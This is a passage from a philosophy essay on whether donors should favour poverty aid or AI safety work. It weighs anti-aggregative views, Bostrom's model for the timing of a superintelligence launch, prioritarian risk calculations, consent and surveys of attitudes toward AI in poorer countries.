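A donor can also reject adding up benefits across people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, describes Sarah, who has $1 million to give. She can donate to GiveDirectly, which would certainly make a real difference to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does basic research on AI. The second gift has a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen thinks Sarah should choose GiveDirectly under the most plausible views that limit aggregation, even if the research would do more good in total.

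This depends on judging claims ex ante, which Heikkinen supports with a case from Johann Frick. A million children will die unless all of them receive one of two vaccines. The first fails in 1 per cent of children, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The second works for everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. Ten thousand children die either way, so the two programmes look the same ex post. Most people would choose the first, under which no child faces more than a 1 per cent risk.

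Greaves and MacAskill think that refusing to add up small benefits would wrongly rule out some duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, makes only a tiny difference to any other person, yet at least some people in such situations have a duty to act. Heikkinen replies that partially aggregative views do count small benefits, unless they compete with something much more serious. On these views, someone can have good reason to vote, but not if voting means leaving a person to die. This is a good answer, and Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

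Part of Heikkinen's case applies only to future people. Heikkinen finds it plausible that being brought into existence is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty, which would give future people a weaker claim even if the benefit were certain. But people alive today stand to lose their lives, and only the small probability weakens their claim. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, Sarah's $1 million would cut each person's risk by 1 in 100 million.

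Heikkinen also accepts Frick's view that other moral reasons can outweigh the strongest individual claim, so the example of Sarah assumes that the research would do more good in total, but not overwhelmingly more. The 580-to-one advantage in the invented example about Amina and Ben might well be overwhelming. With GiveWell's costs and Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI, nets do more good in total for people alive today, so a donor could choose them without rejecting aggregation.

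## Could priority to the worse off favour faster AI development?

Donors fund AI safety work to avert a catastrophe, but advanced AI might also cure diseases and end poverty. If it would, each year of delay would mean more deaths, many among people who are already badly off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that prioritarians therefore have a reason to want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) sooner than they otherwise would.

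### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are now alive. Since about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability of the bad outcome. This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

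Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a risk that high, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. The break-even risk depends heavily on that figure. It would be 33 per cent if success gave people only 60 years instead of 40.

The 97 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that the only alternative is never to launch, but people could instead wait for researchers to make AI safer. Bostrom's next model balances the fall in risk against the deaths during the wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table applies this formula to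 people with different life expectancies, for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

Old or ill people should want an earlier AI launch, because they may not live to see a later one. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose from failure and more to gain from success. They also tend to have fewer years left. Poor countries have younger populations, but not young enough to make up for their lower life expectancy.

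If the people who would benefit most from an early launch are also the worse off, prioritarians should give their interests extra weight, which makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom allows that the best date would be later if being badly off meant dying before about seventy. His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause briefly to test the actual system before deploying it fully.

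### Priority within one gamble

Bostrom gives some people's interests more weight than others'. Final-utility prioritarians also give extra weight to how badly each person would fare if the launch failed, and this can favour caution. Suppose Amina's lifetime well-being will be 30 without superintelligence, 90 if the launch succeeds and 15 if it kills everyone. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching raises her expected well-being when 90 − 75x is more than 30, so the highest acceptable risk is 80 per cent. With logarithmic weights, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 61 per cent, which is ln(90/30) divided by ln(90/15).

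The next table adds Ben, the poor child of 5 and the poor adult of 60, on the assumption that success would bring all of them to 90.

| Person | Level without AI, and if AI kills everyone | Gamma 0 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 30, 15 | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Ben | 80, 40 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Poor child | 33, 3 | 66% | 29% | 6% |
| Poor adult | 38, 30.5 | 87% | 80% | 70% |

As Bostrom expects, poor people can accept more risk than Ben if we give no priority to the worse off. But as gamma rises, the acceptable risk falls for everyone, and it falls furthest for the poor child, who would have one of the worst lives if the launch failed. At a gamma of 2, an even better life after a successful launch would hardly raise the acceptable risk, which could never exceed 50 per cent for Amina or about 9 per cent for the child.

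Otsuka and Voorhoeve reject this kind of weighting, as they did for Cathy. At a gamma of 2, the weighting would rule out a launch with a 50 per cent risk, even though that launch would raise Amina's expected well-being from 30 to 52.5. Expected-utility prioritarians would accept a risk of up to 80 per cent for her, whatever the value of gamma.

A launch affects everyone, so we also have to add up the results across people. Suppose again that one person in ten is like Amina and the rest are like Ben.

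| Highest acceptable risk for the whole population | Gamma 0 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility prioritarianism | 29% | 33% | 41% |
| Final-utility prioritarianism | 29% | 24% | 19% |

Priority to the worse off makes expected-utility prioritarians more willing to launch, because it gives Amina's interests more weight relative to Ben's. It makes final-utility prioritarians less willing, because the extra weight on dying early exceeds the extra weight on Amina's interests. Bostrom's claim that priority favours speed is right for expected-utility prioritarianism but, on these figures, wrong for final-utility prioritarianism.

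One of his own models gives a result in the same direction. It includes a parameter, also called gamma, for how quickly extra years of healthy life lose value to the person who lives them. He sets it at 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life, and finds that the best waiting times become longer. His parameter measures risk aversion, not priority to the worse off, but final-utility prioritarians apply the same kind of curve to each person's gamble.

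### Faster AI and safer AI

Bostrom's argument applies more to attempts to delay AI than to research that would make a launch safer whenever it happened. The possible benefits of AI strengthen Amina's claim to that research. If AI were only a danger, she would lose 15 units in a catastrophe. If a launch is coming anyway and success would take her to 90, failure would leave her 75 units worse off than success.

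Each percentage point cut from the risk is then worth five times as much to her as before. Even without priority to the worse off, it is worth one and a half times as much to her as to Ben. If aid would add three units to her life whatever happened, a risk reduction of 4 percentage points, rather than 20, would match it. That reduction is still far more than a single project could achieve, but its greater value to her gives someone who cares about the poor a reason to want AI to be safe as well as soon.

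The case for faster AI development also depends on how bad Amina's life would be without AI. Suppose ordinary economic development raised her to 60, or 30 if she died early. The highest risk worth taking for her, before giving any priority to the worse off, would then fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Successful aid would therefore weaken the case for taking the risk.

### Would the gains reach the poor?

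On the forum LessWrong, the commenter smith sfu ca asked why we should assume that everyone would get the longer life. Rich people or powerful countries might keep the new medicine for themselves, or it might spread slowly. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would drop from 97 per cent to about 1 in 80,000.

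Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his paper sets aside the question of who gains. This is a serious gap in an argument that relies on the interests of the poor. The table shows how much risk would be acceptable for Amina if a successful launch might leave her at 30.

| Chance that success would benefit Amina | Gamma 0 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
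| 100% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 44% | 25% |
| 10% | 29% | 14% | 6% |

Others in the discussion disagreed about what would happen to people without power. One feared that whoever controlled superintelligence would dominate everyone else for ever, which could be worse than death. Another replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better, and that even mostly selfish rich people might help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. That is some comfort, but low cost hasn't been enough so far, since children still die of malaria because they don't have a bed net that costs only a few dollars.

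### The objection from footnote 21

In footnote 21, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A forum commenter pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second option horrible. But the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

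Bostrom replied that the model only shows when life expectancy rises and leaves out much else that matters. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be different from allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences were equally good. Egalitarians could also object to a lottery, even one that gave everyone the same chance, because it would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives.

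The last reply works for egalitarians but not for final-utility prioritarians, who don't think an outcome is better because everyone shares the same fate. The argument that faster development merely allows technology to advance is weaker, since a company that knowingly launched a system with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing something to happen.

The same commenter re-ran the timing model with a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People now alive do best by waiting about 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from nearly 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

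The loss averages only a tenth of life expectancy, but people wouldn't share it equally. At the model's death rate, about a quarter of those now alive would die during the 11-year delay and lose any chance of a longer life. Many of them would be old, ill or poor. This is the best point in favour of Bostrom's argument, and advocates of a long delay should have an answer to it.

### May some people take the risk for everyone?

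The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He is also troubled that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

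Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) asks for the democratic consent of a majority. Doctors need the informed consent of each patient, but no project that affects everyone could go ahead if each person could veto it. Häggström therefore wants consent to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also warns against judging each new system separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

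Bostrom answers that a surgical patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform a choice whoever makes it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't establish who may act on the result.

Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we already impose risks of death on others without asking, for example by driving to work. But driving is a good bet for nearly everyone, whereas a launch with a 50 per cent risk would lower Ben's expected well-being from 80 to 65, so he could reasonably object.

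Requiring majority consent could also work against the worse off. At that risk, the launch would raise Amina's expected well-being by 22.5 units and lower Ben's by 15. On a claims-based view that compares prospects one by one, Amina therefore has the stronger claim, and her lower level of well-being strengthens it further. But if nine people in ten are like Ben and everyone votes in their own interest, a majority will reject any risk above 20 per cent. Someone who wants both democratic consent and priority to the worse off may have to choose between them, unless waiting would make the launch acceptable to both groups.

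### What people in poorer countries think

Recent surveys give only indirect evidence of what people like Amina would choose. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on interviews with adults in 25 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

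Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only 19 per cent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with half of Americans. Poverty can't fully explain the difference, because the figure was even lower in rich South Korea, at 16 per cent. Many people in poorer countries also knew little about AI. The Living Library notes that 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about it, compared with around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. The survey covered only high- and middle-income countries, so it left out the poorest ones.

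A 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development and academics in Uganda and the UK comes closer. It covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, including Sierra Leone and Uganda, with the UK for comparison, Stuff reports. Nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve education, and half expected it to improve their work and economic opportunities within five years. But in each country between 32 and 50 per cent worried about its effect on their income, and respondents overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules. Two-thirds of respondents used AI every day, so the sample is unlikely to be typical of people in extreme poverty.

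Another poll suggests that concern about AI extends beyond rich countries. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India and Vietnam, about their main worries for the next five years. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third included AI development in their answers.

Hoping for better schools and jobs is very different from consenting to a risk of extinction. We can't tell from any of these results how large a chance of everyone dying a person in extreme poverty would accept for a much longer and richer life, or whether they would rather wait for a safer launch.
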